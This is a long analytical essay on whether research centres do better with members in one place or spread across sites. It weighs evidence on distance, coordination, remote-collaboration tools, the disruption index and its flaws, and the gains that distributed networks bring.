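This finding can be reconciled with the study of 62 projects, in which additional disciplines did no visible harm. The earlier study tested whether projects with more disciplines did worse, while the later one tested whether mixed groups gain less from growing. A team of four from four disciplines may do well while a team of twenty from four disciplines struggles. The later study is more relevant to a large centre, and it counts against the idea that only the number of universities matters. The researchers suggest that smaller, more cohesive units may make better use of diversity.

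### Distance or bureaucracy

The number of universities is an awkward measure because adding a university usually adds both distance and bureaucracy. Harvard and MIT are about two miles apart, but a project between them involves two universities, as does one between MIT and Stanford. In 2003 Cummings and Kiesler called the variable "geographic dispersion", but their journal article on the same 62 projects, *Collaborative research across disciplinary and organizational boundaries* (2005), describes it in terms of university boundaries. The INSciTS slides, which summarise the 2007 results, still list the effect of institutional differences as work in progress.

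Mors and Waguespack (2021), in *Fast Success and Slow Failure*, measured physical distance separately from organisational boundaries. They studied 5,250 teams that submitted drafts between 1995 and 2003 to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open community that writes technical standards for the internet. For each team they calculated the share of author pairs who worked for different organisations and the share who were more than 2,500 miles apart. If the twelve investigators came from four universities in one city, three from each, they would score 0.82 for organisation and 0 for distance. The scores would be reversed if they all worked for one company, with three on each of four continents and every site more than 2,500 miles from the others.

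Teams with either kind of dispersion published successful drafts faster than other teams did, but took longer to give up on failed ones. Mors and Waguespack think that people put up with the difficulty of working with a distant partner only when an idea is promising, which would explain the quick successes. They think dispersed teams are slower to stop because they have invested more and because stopping is hard to discuss at a distance.

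Selection makes distance look less harmful here than it is, because people save distant partners for their best ideas, just as it made proximity look more useful than it was in the studies of neighbours. A research centre may lose the benefit of this selection, because its grant fixes many of the partnerships in advance, and its weak projects may still be slow to fail. That would be expensive if a weak project kept its staff and laboratory space for an extra year. But the internet teams were writing documents, which need no shared equipment, so their experience may be a poor guide to how fast a chemistry project finishes.

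Another way to separate distance from bureaucracy is to study sites that have the same employer. In *Expertise and Collaboration in the Geographically Dispersed Organization*, Boh, Ren and colleagues (2007) examined 493 local and dispersed projects over five years in one professional services organisation. They argue that managers avoid staffing a project across sites unless a distant expert helps to meet the customer's needs, and that dispersed projects earn more when they match expertise to the work better. On this account, distance is enough of a drawback for managers to avoid it even within one organisation, although the right expert can outweigh it.

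None of these studies separates the penalty caused by distance from the penalty caused by bureaucracy. Knowing the split would help funders, because common contracts might remove some of the bureaucracy for far less than the cost of a building.

### Working side by side

Dividing tasks and transferring knowledge both predicted success in the 491 projects, but the two can conflict. Dividing tasks cleanly between four sites means that most of the 54 cross-site pairs no longer need to talk. A complete division would eliminate the work of coordinating the sites, but the centre would then be four separate projects sharing one grant. Transferring knowledge, by contrast, gives people at different sites more to talk about.

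A funder that looks only at paper counts may not notice when a centre has split up like this, because groups can publish plenty without working together. To find out whether a centre is integrated, the funder would have to ask whether the chemists' results changed what the modellers did next.

For that to happen, people have to learn from each other, and they seem to do this less at a distance. RealKM (2024), a knowledge management magazine, summarises an analysis of 40 years of collaborations. The analysis found that researchers who started working with colleagues from a new field were more likely to publish in that field themselves later if those colleagues were local. The difference appeared in every discipline and was especially large in science and engineering. Selection may explain some of it, since a researcher who already wants to change fields has good reason to look for a teacher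 nearby.

### When remote work succeeds

Based on the successes and failures they had seen, Olson and Olson proposed four conditions under which a remote group has a chance of success. They offered these as hypotheses for others to test.

| Condition | Meaning | A case where it held | A case where it was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common ground | People share knowledge and know that they share it | Telecommunications engineers with years on the same software | Staff in London who waited 45 minutes for colleagues in Chicago, unaware of a snowstorm there |
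| Loosely coupled work | Tasks are routine or depend little on each other | Space physicists who watched live data together but did their detailed analysis locally | Engineers diagnosing mechanical faults between continents |
| Readiness to collaborate | People want to share and gain by it | Clinicians who needed large numbers of patients for trials | AIDS laboratory researchers who feared losing control of their data |
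| Readiness for the technology | People have the equipment and the habits to use it | Boeing teams that already used video and audio conferences | Staff at a computer company who had hardly shared files before and had no training in the new system |

Coupling is probably the most important condition in choosing a centre's layout. Olson and Olson use the word to mean how much communication the work requires. Tightly coupled work is ambiguous, and each person's next step depends on what the others have just found. When remote groups tried such work, they tended to reorganise it until each difficult part belonged to one site. One software team, for example, divided its design into modules and gave each to a single site.

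The telecommunications project is the most interesting of the successes, because it had more than 1,000 engineers at four main sites and involved design, which is usually tightly coupled. But the design work had become closer to routine because the engineers were so familiar with it. The structure of the software had barely changed in over a decade, everyone knew who owned which part, and all the sites followed the same detailed process. A newcomer took about two years to learn what the veterans knew.

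A new research centre usually has members from different fields, unsettled methods, and no clear division of tasks between groups. On Olson and Olson's account, the early years are the worst time for such a centre to be dispersed, and a mature programme with stable methods should suffer much less.

### After video and shared documents

All the projects in the first two NSF studies predate the tools that a dispersed team would now use. *Disrupting Science* (2022) dates Zoom and Google Drive to 2012, Slack to 2013, the shared scientific editor Overleaf to 2014 and Microsoft Teams to 2017. In the meetings that Olson and Olson watched, getting everybody connected sometimes took half an hour. Judith Olson told The New York Times, in *Do Chance Meetings at the Office Boost Innovation* (2021), that distance now matters much less and that "we're actually inching closer and closer to replicating the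 office".

Some recent evidence supports her. In *The Collective Intelligence of Remote Teams*, Woolley, Riedl and Malone (2021) report on more than 5,000 people in over 1,300 groups and conclude that remote groups can be as effective as face-to-face groups. But the groups worked on set tasks, so the result is less informative about a project that runs for five years across several employers.

Other evidence is less favourable. Physics World's *Remote work expands collaboration networks but reduces research impact, study suggests* reports an analysis by Sara Venturini of MIT and colleagues, who found that academics who switched to hybrid work and remote collaboration did less impactful research. The average distance between co-authors' institutions also rose sharply after 2022. However, research impact is very different from coordination, and the academics who switched may already have differed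 from those who did not.

The closest thing to a test of Olson and Olson's framework with modern tools is *A "Distance Matters" Paradox* (2022), a study of a US national laboratory with about 2,000 employees. Researchers observed the laboratory for ten months from September 2020, when the pandemic had moved nearly all its work online, and also used interviews and a survey. Individual teams worked together very well at a distance but had trouble working with other teams. Each team had chosen the software that suited it best, and one member of the business support staff ended up using nine collaboration tools when she needed the functions of only two. People could follow their own team's progress in its chat channel but had no equivalent view of the other teams their work depended on.

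The laboratory had a single employer, so differences between universities can't explain these problems. Many of its teams had presumably worked together in person before the pandemic, so they would have had common ground that a new consortium lacks. The study has no comparable observations from before the move online, and teams in the same building can also fail to talk to each other. None of the recent studies repeats Cummings and Kiesler's comparison of projects by number of universities, so it is unknown how much working across universities harms projects today.

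Still, the pattern matters for a research centre, because integration depends largely on links between specialist teams. Better tools may have reduced the problems of distance much more within a team of modellers than between the modellers and the chemists. Making everyone use the same software is not enough to solve this. The researchers found that a strong central IT department made work between teams easier but could hinder work within them, for example when a team had to give up a tool it had adapted to its own needs.

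## Whether teams in one place make more breakthroughs

Slow replies and repeated simulations delay a project, but a funder might accept the delay if a dispersed team's results are just as original. Comparing originality across millions of papers requires a measure that a computer can calculate, and most researchers use the disruption index. Much of the evidence that distance reduces breakthroughs depends on this index, which has a serious flaw.

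### The disruption index

The index needs three counts:

- F: later papers that cite the paper but nothing on its reference list
- B: later papers that cite both the paper and something on its reference list
- R: later papers that cite something on the reference list but not the paper itself

The score is

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

A paper scores 1 if later papers cite it but none cite its sources. It scores −1 if every later paper that cites it or any of its sources cites both the paper and at least one source.

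Suppose F is 10, B is 5 and R is 35. Then D = 5/50 = 0.10, which is a high score. Now suppose the same paper had listed more references. Fifteen later papers still cite it, but three of the ten that cited none of its original references do cite one of the added ones, so F falls to 7 and B rises to 8. There are also more papers that cite one of its references without citing the paper itself, so R rises to 85. Now D = −1/100 = −0.01, so the score has changed from disruptive to slightly the opposite, although the research is the same.

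The index does capture something that citation counts miss. *Disrupting Science* compares two physics papers with similar citation counts. One introduced a model of how systems such as sandpiles organise themselves into a critical state, and later authors usually cite it without citing the papers it references. The other reported a Bose–Einstein condensate, an exotic state of matter, in a gas of sodium atoms. Later authors nearly always cite it alongside the work by Bose and Einstein that predicted the effect seventy years earlier, so it scores low. But the sodium experiment won Wolfgang Ketterle a share of a Nobel Prize, and many people would call it a breakthrough.

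Most papers score very close to zero, so researchers choose a cut-off and call everything above it disruptive. If the cut-off is zero, even a paper with F = 11, B = 10 and R = 10,000 counts as disruptive, though it scores only 0.0001.

### Twenty million papers

Lin and colleagues used that generous cut-off in the best-known study of distance and breakthroughs. They measured the average distance between team members' cities for 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patent applications from 1976 to 2020. The share of papers that were disruptive fell from 28% when all the authors were in one city to 22% when they were more than 600 km apart on average. For patents, it fell from 67% to 55%.

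But remote teams are also larger than onsite teams, and they became common during the same decades in which disruption scores fell throughout science. A raw comparison therefore sets many recent remote papers against many old onsite ones. Lin and colleagues added controls step by step. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between teams in several cities and teams in one in their chance of producing disruptive work.

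| Controls | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.8 | −7.5 |
| Team size | −3.8 | −7.1 |
| Team size and period | −2.6 | −7.6 |
| The same, plus field | −2.6 | −5.8 |
| The same, plus the individual author or inventor | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| The same, plus career age, mix of disciplines and strength of ties | −0.9 | −0.8 |

For patents, comparing each person's remote work with their own onsite work is enough to remove most of the gap between remote and onsite teams. Inventors who work in remote teams seem to produce less disruptive patents wherever their partners are.

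With all controls included, the chance of a disruptive paper is 20.4% for teams at zero distance and 19.5% for teams more than 600 km apart. A centre that published a hundred papers would produce about one fewer disruptive paper if its teams were dispersed. The difference is statistically significant, but almost any difference would be in a sample of more than 13 million papers. In the same model, each additional author lowers the chance by 1.5 points, so adding one colleague lowers it more than spreading the team over several cities.

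The controls also don't account for how scientists choose which projects to do with distant collaborators. If a scientist contributes data to distant consortia but develops her speculative ideas with the laboratory next door, her remote papers will be less disruptive even if distance does no harm.

"Onsite" here means in the same city, so the result bears on whether a team should be in one city or several, not on whether it should share a building. Before any controls, 24% of papers from teams in several cities within one time zone were disruptive, compared with 22% from teams that crossed time zones. Most of the raw gap between onsite and distributed teams was therefore present even when the distributed teams shared a time zone.

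Teams whose members work farther apart seem to produce less disruptive papers, but their papers gained more citations in their first five years. A funder who judged centres by citations would therefore prefer a distributed layout.

### Who has the idea

Some journals ask authors to state what each of them did. Lin and colleagues collected 89,575 of these statements from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*, and found 21,373 scientists who had published with both onsite and remote teams. The table gives the share of papers on which the same scientist took part in each task when working in onsite and remote teams.

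| Task | Onsite | Remote |
|---|---|---|
| Conceiving the research | 63% | 51% |
| Writing the paper | 60% | 49% |
| Analysing data | 58% | 50% |
| Performing experiments | 42% | 43% |

Scientists in remote teams are less likely to help conceive the research, partly because remote teams are bigger and a smaller share of a bigger team thinks up the project. When Lin and colleagues held team size, field and period constant, the gap between remote and on-site scientists shrank from 12 percentage points to 5.4. They also followed 15,294 pairs of scientists who had worked together both in the same city and in different cities. Both members helped to conceive the research 33.5% of the time when they were in the same city and 28.3% when they were not, and the controls reduced this gap to 2 points.

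I find this more persuasive than the disruption scores because it doesn't depend on citations, but it doesn't prove that distance keeps people out of the early discussions. A team that needs images from a rare microscope will recruit whoever runs it, and that person will often live elsewhere and join after the others have settled on the idea.

Distance seems to matter more when one partner is much better known. In onsite teams, two co-authors had about a 34% chance of conceiving the research together, however different their citation records. In remote teams, the chance was 33% for co-authors with equal records but 23% when one had 10,000 times as many citations. Lin and colleagues suggest that the onsite figure partly reflects students working with their supervisors. Even so, a director of a distributed centre has reason to worry that junior staff at smaller sites will process samples for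 projects that senior people planned elsewhere.

### Teams that split up

Carl Benedikt Frey, one of the three researchers who studied 20 million papers, also wrote *Disrupting Science* with Chinchih Chen and Giorgio Presidente. They used the same database, but defined a team as an exact set of co-authors and looked for teams whose geographic spread had changed. For example, if three colleagues at Oxford publish together, then do so again after one moves to Edinburgh, the team has become distributed without changing its members. They counted a team as disruptive in a given year if its average score was in the top 10% of all scores.

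According to one study's introduction, a team becomes about 2 percentage points less likely to produce disruptive research after it splits, compared with an average chance of about 10%. But the average change within a team is much smaller.

| Comparison | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Distributed teams against colocated teams, no adjustments | −5.3 |
| The same, within one field and year | −2.0 |
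| The same team before and after a change of layout | −0.6 |
| The same, also adjusting for how long the team has published together | −0.4 |

The last adjustment matters because teams become less disruptive by about 0.9 points for each year in which they publish, and older teams are also more likely to have split. The before-and-after comparison shows no clear effect in the first two years after a split and reaches 2 points only in the third and fourth. The fourth-year estimate is 2.7 points, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to about 5.

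An appendix reports a coefficient from a different statistical model. The coefficient is a change in the logarithm of the odds of disruptive work. For a team with a 10% chance of such work, it amounts to a fall of about 1.3 percentage points. The text wrongly describes it as a fall of 15 percentage points, which makes the effect look far larger.

Chen, Frey and Presidente also tried a stricter definition of a breakthrough, counting only the top 1% of scores. Splitting a team across locations lowered its chance of a breakthrough by about 0.1 percentage points, a tenth of the average chance. The relative loss may therefore be somewhat bigger for rarer successes, though this estimate is less precise.

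Distributed teams tended to produce less disruptive work than co-located teams before 1990, in the 1990s and in the 2000s. In the 2010s the estimated relationship between distribution and disruption was slightly positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. For the years after 2015 it was positive and statistically significant. *Remote Breakthroughs*, a New Things Under the Sun review of this research, suggests that things have changed "possibly dramatically" as the technology for remote collaboration has improved.

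Chen, Frey and Presidente also credit the technology, and tested the idea with data on broadband. Their model can be written as

effect of distribution = −1.0 + 1.6 × broadband subscriptions per person

in percentage points. The penalty shrinks as connections improve and reaches zero at about 0.62 subscriptions per person, which was also the highest level in their data. By this estimate, broadband could make the penalty disappear but could not turn it into an advantage. The estimate of 1.6 is also imprecise, and passes only the loosest of the usual tests of significance.

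To explain an actual advantage, they looked at where people moved. Since 2010, teams have become more disruptive when a split raised the average ranking of their members' universities, perhaps because a member who moves to a stronger university can now pass on what she learns there. But the model has no separate term for all the other splits since 2010, so if splits in general had become less harmful by then, the apparent benefit of better universities could reflect that change instead.

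### How much the two studies disagree

| | Lin and colleagues | *Disrupting Science* |
|---|---|---|
| "Together" means | Every author in one city | Every author at one institution |
| "Disruptive" means | A score above zero | A score in the top 10% |
| Main comparison | The same author's papers with different teams | The same team before and after a change of layout |
| Recent years | Everything after 2000 in one group | Separate estimates for the 2000s, the 2010s and after 2015 |
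| Loss after controls | 0.9 points from 20.4% | 0.6 points from about 10% |

A team with members at two universities in one city counts as onsite in one study but as distributed in the institutional study. The institutional study's distributed group therefore includes many teams whose members can easily meet in person, which should make its penalty smaller if distance is the cause. The cut-offs also select different papers, because a paper that scores just above zero will rarely be in the top tenth.

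Over the whole period, though, the two studies' estimates are similar, with a loss of about 4% of the starting chance in one and about 6% in the other. They differ mainly over the recent past, where Lin and colleagues used periods too broad to contradict the other study. They compared papers from before and after 2000 and found that the penalty fell from 1.3 points to 0.8. A penalty that persisted through the 2000s and vanished in the 2010s could produce the same average. For patents, they found that the penalty rose from 0.6 to 0.9, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that better tools reduced it.

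The reversal may also have arisen because recent papers had little time to attract citations. The data in *Disrupting Science* stop in 2020, so a paper from 2016 had only about four years. In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) tested how the length of this period affects a related finding, that small teams are more disruptive than large ones. Large teams looked more disruptive when only citations from a paper's first five years were counted, but small teams did when the period was at least ten years. They think small teams' best work takes longer to gain recognition.

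If work by people in one place also takes longer to gain recognition, results from the most recent papers would overstate how well distributed teams do. *Disrupting Science* allows for the short time all recent papers have had to be noticed, but not for the possibility that this affects one kind of team more. Recalculating the results with citations up to 2026 would do much to settle the question. Until someone does this, I think it is plausible that the penalty for distributed teams has faded, but doubtful that it has reversed.

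### Why long reference lists lower the score

The claim that small teams are more disruptive, one of the best-known results in the study of science, comes from a 2019 paper in *Nature* by Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that it is largely a product of the index used to measure disruption. Across 47 million papers, they found that the average score falls steeply as the reference list grows, drops below zero at about 11 references, reaches its lowest point at about 30, and then stays close to zero.

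A longer reference list affects the score in two ways, both of which appeared in the example with 7, 8 and 85. It moves papers from F to B, because a later author has more chances to cite one of the sources as well. It also increases R, which enlarges the denominator and pushes every score towards zero.

Huang and Xie shuffled the citations to show that the score can fall without any difference in the science. Each paper kept roughly the same number of references and citations, but a computer chose at random which papers they connected. This removed any information about real breakthroughs, yet the score still fell as the number of references rose, by about 85% as much as in the real data.

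Reference lists vary with team size, though larger teams do not always cite more. In Huang and Xie's own figures for the 1980s, single-author papers average 24.7 references and papers with ten or more authors average 22.3. But single authors write many more papers with very short lists, and the index is most sensitive when lists are short.

Huang and Xie then randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their reference lists were only as long as those of single-author papers, and recalculated the scores. Larger teams now scored as more disruptive, reversing the well-known pattern. This happened whether they counted citations over two years or thirty.

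They also propose a new index that compares a paper with one reference at a time. For each reference *r*,

D(*r*) = (F*ᵣ* − B*ᵣ*) / (F*ᵣ* + B*ᵣ* + R*ᵣ*)

where the three counts now concern only the paper and that single reference. The paper's score is the average over its reference list, so a longer list no longer lowers it automatically. On this index, too, larger teams do better. The average rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

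Huang and Xie tested how well each index picks out papers that experts consider important. They calculated the chance that a randomly chosen recognised paper scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, where 50% is no better than guessing.

| Recognised papers | Standard index | One reference at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Turing Award (computer science) | 79% | 94% |
| Nobel Prize | 73% | 98% |
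| Lasker Awards (biomedicine) | 60% | 98% |
| Test of Time awards (computer science) | 55% | 94% |
| *Physical Review* milestones (physics) | 40% | 98% |
| *Science* Breakthrough of the Year | 26% | 95% |

The standard index performs badly, because papers behind the discoveries that the editors of *Science* chose as breakthroughs usually score lower on it than ordinary papers do.

The new index has its own weakness in that it gives high scores to famous papers. Suppose a reference has 100 citations, and 5% of the papers citing the new work also cite that reference. If the new work has 1,000 citations, 950 papers cite only the new work, 50 cite both and 50 cite only the reference, which gives a score of 0.86. If the new work has 20 citations, the counts are 19, 1 and 99, and the score is 0.15. Yet both works displaced the reference to the same extent among the people who cited them. Prize-winning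 papers have very many citations, so the new index would probably pick them out even if it measured little except fame.

Not everyone has accepted the reversal on team size. Lin, Li and Wu, answering earlier critics, adjusted for the number of references in a regression and still found that small teams were more disruptive over ten years or more. They also held the number of citations constant, which Huang and Xie did not do when they deleted references. The two groups are therefore asking slightly different questions, and the dispute remains open. Still, basing the layout of a research centre on small differences in the standard index would be unwise.

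### Whether the distance result survives

Huang and Xie did not test the effect of distance. If teams in several cities also write longer reference lists than teams in one city, the same flaw would make them look less disruptive than they are.

Lin and colleagues controlled for team size and for the individual author, but not for the number of references. Those controls probably help a little, since some of the differences in reference lists come from team size and author. But a scientist may well cite more when a project draws on the literature of three distant laboratories, and none of their controls would account for this.

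Their cut-off of zero protects their result from the dilution that pushes scores towards zero, because D is above zero whenever F is greater than B, whatever the value of R. The movement of papers from F to B can still affect the result. In the worked example, it changed F and B from 10 and 5 to 7 and 8, which by their rule turns a disruptive paper into an ordinary one. Both problems can affect *Disrupting Science*, which sets its cut-off at the top 10%. However, it compares the same team with itself, and a team's citing habits may change little when one member moves.

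Lin and colleagues report a penalty of only 0.9 points, so even a modest difference in how many references onsite and remote teams cite might account for all of it. They do not report those counts, so the difference might also account for none of it.

A second measure, which doesn't use references, counts the papers that introduced a new scientific concept, such as the name of a new algorithm, and the patents that introduced a new technology code. Onsite teams introduced a new concept in 0.40% of their papers, compared with 0.32% for remote teams. For patents, the shares were 3.33% and 3.22%.

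This answers part of the objection, since a new term can appear in a paper however long its reference list is. The relative fall for papers, about a fifth, is also close to the raw fall in disruption. But controls removed more than four-fifths of the raw fall in disruption, and Lin and colleagues report the figures on new concepts without controls. If controls reduced the difference in new concepts by a similar proportion, less than 0.02 percentage points would remain. New terms are also a questionable measure of breakthroughs, because some important results need no new vocabulary and many new terms lead to no important work.

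*Knowledge Independence Breeds Disruption but Limits Recognition* comes closest to a replication, though it is mainly about whether the works a paper cites also cite each other. Its model of nearly 10 million papers includes distance, on a six-level scale from one department to several countries, along with the number of references, team size and several other features of each paper. Greater distance still went with less disruption, but the effect was very small. One standard deviation more distance went with a disruption score 0.023 standard deviations lower. Distance nevertheless mattered more than team size in the same model.

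That study uses a version of the index without R, D = (F − B) / (F + B). The worked example would score 0.33 with the short list and −0.07 with the long one, so this version needs a control for references just as much, and the study includes one. It does not control for the individual author. When Lin and colleagues added that control, it removed over 40% of the remaining gap for papers. But the study does control for whether a team's sources cite each other. Distant teams tend to draw on more closely linked sources, and if distance causes this, the model understates the harm that distance does.

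The distance result held in one test that controlled for references and in another that controlled for authors, but no study here controls for both. No one has applied Huang and Xie's new index to distance either. I would expect distant teams to score well on it because they receive more citations and the index rewards citations, so a good score would be weak evidence that distance helps people make discoveries.

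### Evidence that does not use the index

The Harvard study by Lee and colleagues used plain citation counts, and its results fit with the rise in highly cited papers among new neighbours at Jussieu. Papers were cited more when their first and last authors worked near each other, even over distances of less than a kilometre, but distance between other pairs of authors showed no such pattern. In biomedicine, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last author usually runs the laboratory. If distance does matter, it seems to matter between these two people, who shape the project, and apparently not for middle authors such as a statistician.

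This appears to contradict the finding that more distant teams receive more citations, but the two studies made different comparisons. Lee and colleagues compared papers from one university, Harvard, by where two key authors worked. Lin and colleagues used papers from around the world and averaged the distances between all the authors of each one. A paper with authors in four countries may gain readers in each of them. *Disrupting Science* agrees with the Harvard study when it tracks the same people over time, finding that a team's citations fell by about 6% after it split.

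The pandemic might offer a cleaner test, because it sent nearly everybody home at once. In *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*, Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.6 million preprints, papers that authors post online before a journal has accepted them. They found that the distance between co-authors rose, as Physics World reported. They also found that the number of citations a preprint received in its first year had been growing for years but declined after 2020, even when they left out research on Covid-19.

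Venturini and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer face-to-face meetings lowered the quality of research, but their data can't establish that. They compare one period with another, without a group of scientists who kept working in person, so anything else that changed after 2020 could be responsible, including closed laboratories, disrupted childcare and a shift in what people were writing about. They also don't know who worked remotely, and they count a preprint by two people in one department as local even if both wrote it at home.

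Within each period, citations were highest for a middle range of distances. The researchers mark their own team on the chart, whose members were on average about 3,500 km apart.

The cleanest causal evidence comes from an experiment that Lin and colleagues cite to support their argument. In *Virtual Communication Curbs Creative Idea Generation* (2022), Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav randomly assigned pairs to think up ideas either in the same room or over video, first in a laboratory and then with engineers at a company in five countries. The video pairs produced fewer creative ideas, but they did at least as well at choosing which of their ideas to pursue.

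Brucks and Levav also tracked where people looked. People on video kept their eyes on the screen, while people in the same room looked around more. The researchers argue that a narrower gaze goes with narrower thinking. If they are right, turning off the camera might solve the problem in a way that a faster connection won't.

Most of the participants in the experiment were not scientists, and they worked only briefly on a task someone else had set. Research ideas, by contrast, often take months of conversation, and people who are apart can think alone between calls. Even so, the experiment and the contribution statements both suggest that a dispersed centre is at its greatest disadvantage while its members are deciding what to study, and that it loses much less once they have chosen.

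## What a distributed network gains

A distributed network can include researchers who are unlikely to move. The best microscopist for a project may have a laboratory, students and a family in another city, and a fifth of her time could be more useful to the centre than all of another microscopist's. The network can also use some instruments that can't be moved. Researchers at separate sites may go on disagreeing for longer, which is useful when the first opinion to spread is wrong. For these reasons, a funder may want a dispersed team even though it spends more time on coordination and may come up with fewer new ideas at the start.

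### Partners at other universities

Jones, Wuchty and Uzzi (2008), in *Multi-University Research Teams*, examined 4.2 million papers from 662 US universities, published between 1975 and 2005. In science and engineering, the share with authors at more than one of these universities quadrupled, to about a third. After adjusting for subfield, team size and year, teams at one university wrote papers with above-average citations 32.7% of the time from 1995 onwards. The chance was 2.9 percentage points higher for teams at two universities.

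The benefit depended heavily on which universities worked together. Jones and colleagues ranked universities by the citations to their purely in-house papers, so that outside partners couldn't raise a university's rank. When both universities were in the top 5%, the chance rose by 6.2 percentage points from 37.2%. The gain was smaller for lower-ranked universities, and slightly negative when both were in the bottom 80%. When a stronger university worked with a weaker one, their joint papers usually did better than the weaker one's own papers and worse than the stronger one's, but were closer to the stronger one's.

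A funder who spreads a centre over several universities to satisfy several regions should therefore not expect the results that Harvard gets by working with Stanford. Even those results probably overstate the benefit of distance, because people tend to work with distant partners only on their best ideas. Colleagues at both universities can also spread the word about a joint paper, and teams whose members are farther apart tend to get more citations even when their work is less disruptive.

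The gain is not universal either. Clancy describes a study by Freeman, Ganguli and Murciano-Goroff of 126,000 papers. When all the authors were in the United States, papers by distant co-authors received as many citations as papers by nearby ones in two of the three fields. Papers by international teams received fewer in all three. There is still a reasonable case for working at a distance, because the right partner can make up for its disadvantages.

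### Bitnet and the middle-ranked universities

In the 1980s American universities began joining Bitnet, an early network for email and file transfer. Three of the universities in one data set had connected by 1981, and 225 had by 1990. Because the universities joined in different years, *Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2006) could compare pairs of universities before and after both had connected, using other pairs as a control. It counted their joint papers in seven electrical engineering journals.

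Once both universities had joined the network, they became about 40% more likely to publish together in a given year. When only one had joined, there was no significant change, as expected, since email requires both to be connected. Collaboration also did not rise in the years before a pair connected. These checks make it less likely that the increase came from ambitious universities joining the network and hiring more collaborative engineers at the same time, though Agrawal and Goldfarb concede that they can't rule this out. The 40% increase is from a very low base, since the average pair of universities published together in only about 0.13% of years.

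Most of the change involved universities in the middle of the ranking. Agrawal and Goldfarb divided 270 universities into thirds by their federal research grants. Collaboration between a top and a middle university rose by 133%, while collaboration between top universities did not rise significantly. Middle universities also published more papers overall in the seven journals. A likely reason is division of labour. A department with an expensive laser could run an experiment and send the data to a department that had the skill to analyse them but no laser. The journals published roughly the same number of papers throughout, so the data can show that more universities took part but not that engineers did more research in total.

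This does not contradict what Jones and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. Jones and colleagues found that top universities gained most in citations when they worked with each other, whereas here middle universities gained most in access when working with top universities became cheaper. A public funder could reasonably want either outcome.

The increase between top and middle universities was several times as large for pairs less than about 100 km apart, such as MIT and Northeastern University in the Boston area, as for more distant pairs. Email seems to have been most useful to people who could also meet. In a sample of 163 of the collaborations, a significant fraction were between people who had once been at the same university, mostly as professor and student. So a network's reach depends partly on time its members spent together earlier.

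In *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022) studied how the Bitnet computer network affected patenting. After a university joined, inventors with ties to that university patented substantially more, and the increase came from new teams of inventors. Company inventors without university ties had no such increase. The new partners may have been strangers, in which case the network also helped people find each other, which the studies of neighbouring laboratories would not suggest. They may equally well have been acquaintances who had never patented together.

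### Losing colleagues

Another way to judge how much scientists gain from nearby colleagues is to see what happens when those colleagues leave. In 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities. Some departments lost several of their best people within months while others lost nobody, for reasons unrelated to the future productivity of those who stayed.

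Waldinger (2008), in *Peer Effects in Science*, followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who remained. Professors did not become less productive when their departments lost excellent colleagues, but they did when they lost a co-author, whether or not the two had worked in the same place. Losing a co-author of average quality reduced an average scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. The quality of the local faculty was very important for doctoral students, however, and Waldinger suggests that young researchers depend on their department because they don't yet belong to a network outside it.

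The result for professors is hard to reconcile with the idea that talented neighbours make everybody better, but it may apply less to a modern research centre. Scientists in the 1930s often published alone, and a German professor typically ran a separate institute with its own assistants, so a theoretical physicist could carry on as before if a chemist nearby left. A battery modeller today would soon lack new data to work with if experimental colleagues left.

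More recent evidence points the same way. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active. The co-authors' quality-adjusted publication rate fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The losses depended mainly on how close a co-author's subject was to the dead scientist's, and much less on whether the two had worked near each other. The co-authors seem to have lost a source of ideas, even when they had worked far from the scientist who died.

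Inventors in industry seem to depend more on who else is in town. Kodak, the photographic film maker, employed more than half the inventors in Rochester, New York, until digital cameras destroyed its main business. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of inventors in the city fell by about half relative to other cities. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, Moretti (2019) studied Rochester inventors who worked neither for Kodak nor in photography. Their patent output fell by about a fifth compared with that of similar inventors elsewhere.

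Moretti also followed prolific inventors in 179 American city regions as they moved and as the clusters around them grew or shrank. The relationship was roughly

patents per inventor ∝ (inventors in the same field and city)^0.0662

so doubling the size of a cluster raises each inventor's output by 4.7%. The increase came after a move and not before it, which is some protection against selection. If every city had the same number of inventors in each field, Moretti calculates, the United States would produce about 11% fewer patents a year.

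The two parts of the study are only roughly consistent. With an exponent of 0.0662, halving a cluster should lower output by about 4%, not by a fifth. Kodak's collapse may have hurt its neighbours in other ways, such as by taking away customers and suppliers, or a sudden loss may do more damage than the ordinary differences between cities.

Moretti lists the work on dismissed and dead scientists among the studies that did not find positive effects of this kind. Some of the disagreement is probably because the studies covered different groups of people. More than 90% of the patents Moretti studied came from inventors at private firms, and only about 4% came from universities. A large cluster may help company inventors find better jobs without moving house, but tenured professors gain little from job openings at nearby firms. Moretti's estimates do not separate the effect of better job matches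 from that of learning.

Moretti's clusters also cover large areas. The San Francisco cluster stretches from Santa Rosa to San Jose, more than 150 km by road. If the exponent applied to scientists, adding a centre of 200 people to a cluster of 2,000 would raise everyone's output by about 0.6%. A distributed centre with sites in Boston, San Francisco and San Diego could keep its biologists in three of the country's strongest clusters, while a new building in a small town would take them out of all three. Moretti's findings are a reason to avoid isolated sites, but they don't show whether a centre should have one site or several.

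### CERN

Sometimes the instrument determines where a centre's researchers are based. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, runs the Large Hadron Collider, which accelerates protons round a 27-kilometre underground ring and collides them. No university could have its own, and CERN could not employ everyone who wants to use it. It has a few thousand employees and more than 10,000 visiting scientists, most of whom work for universities and institutes elsewhere.

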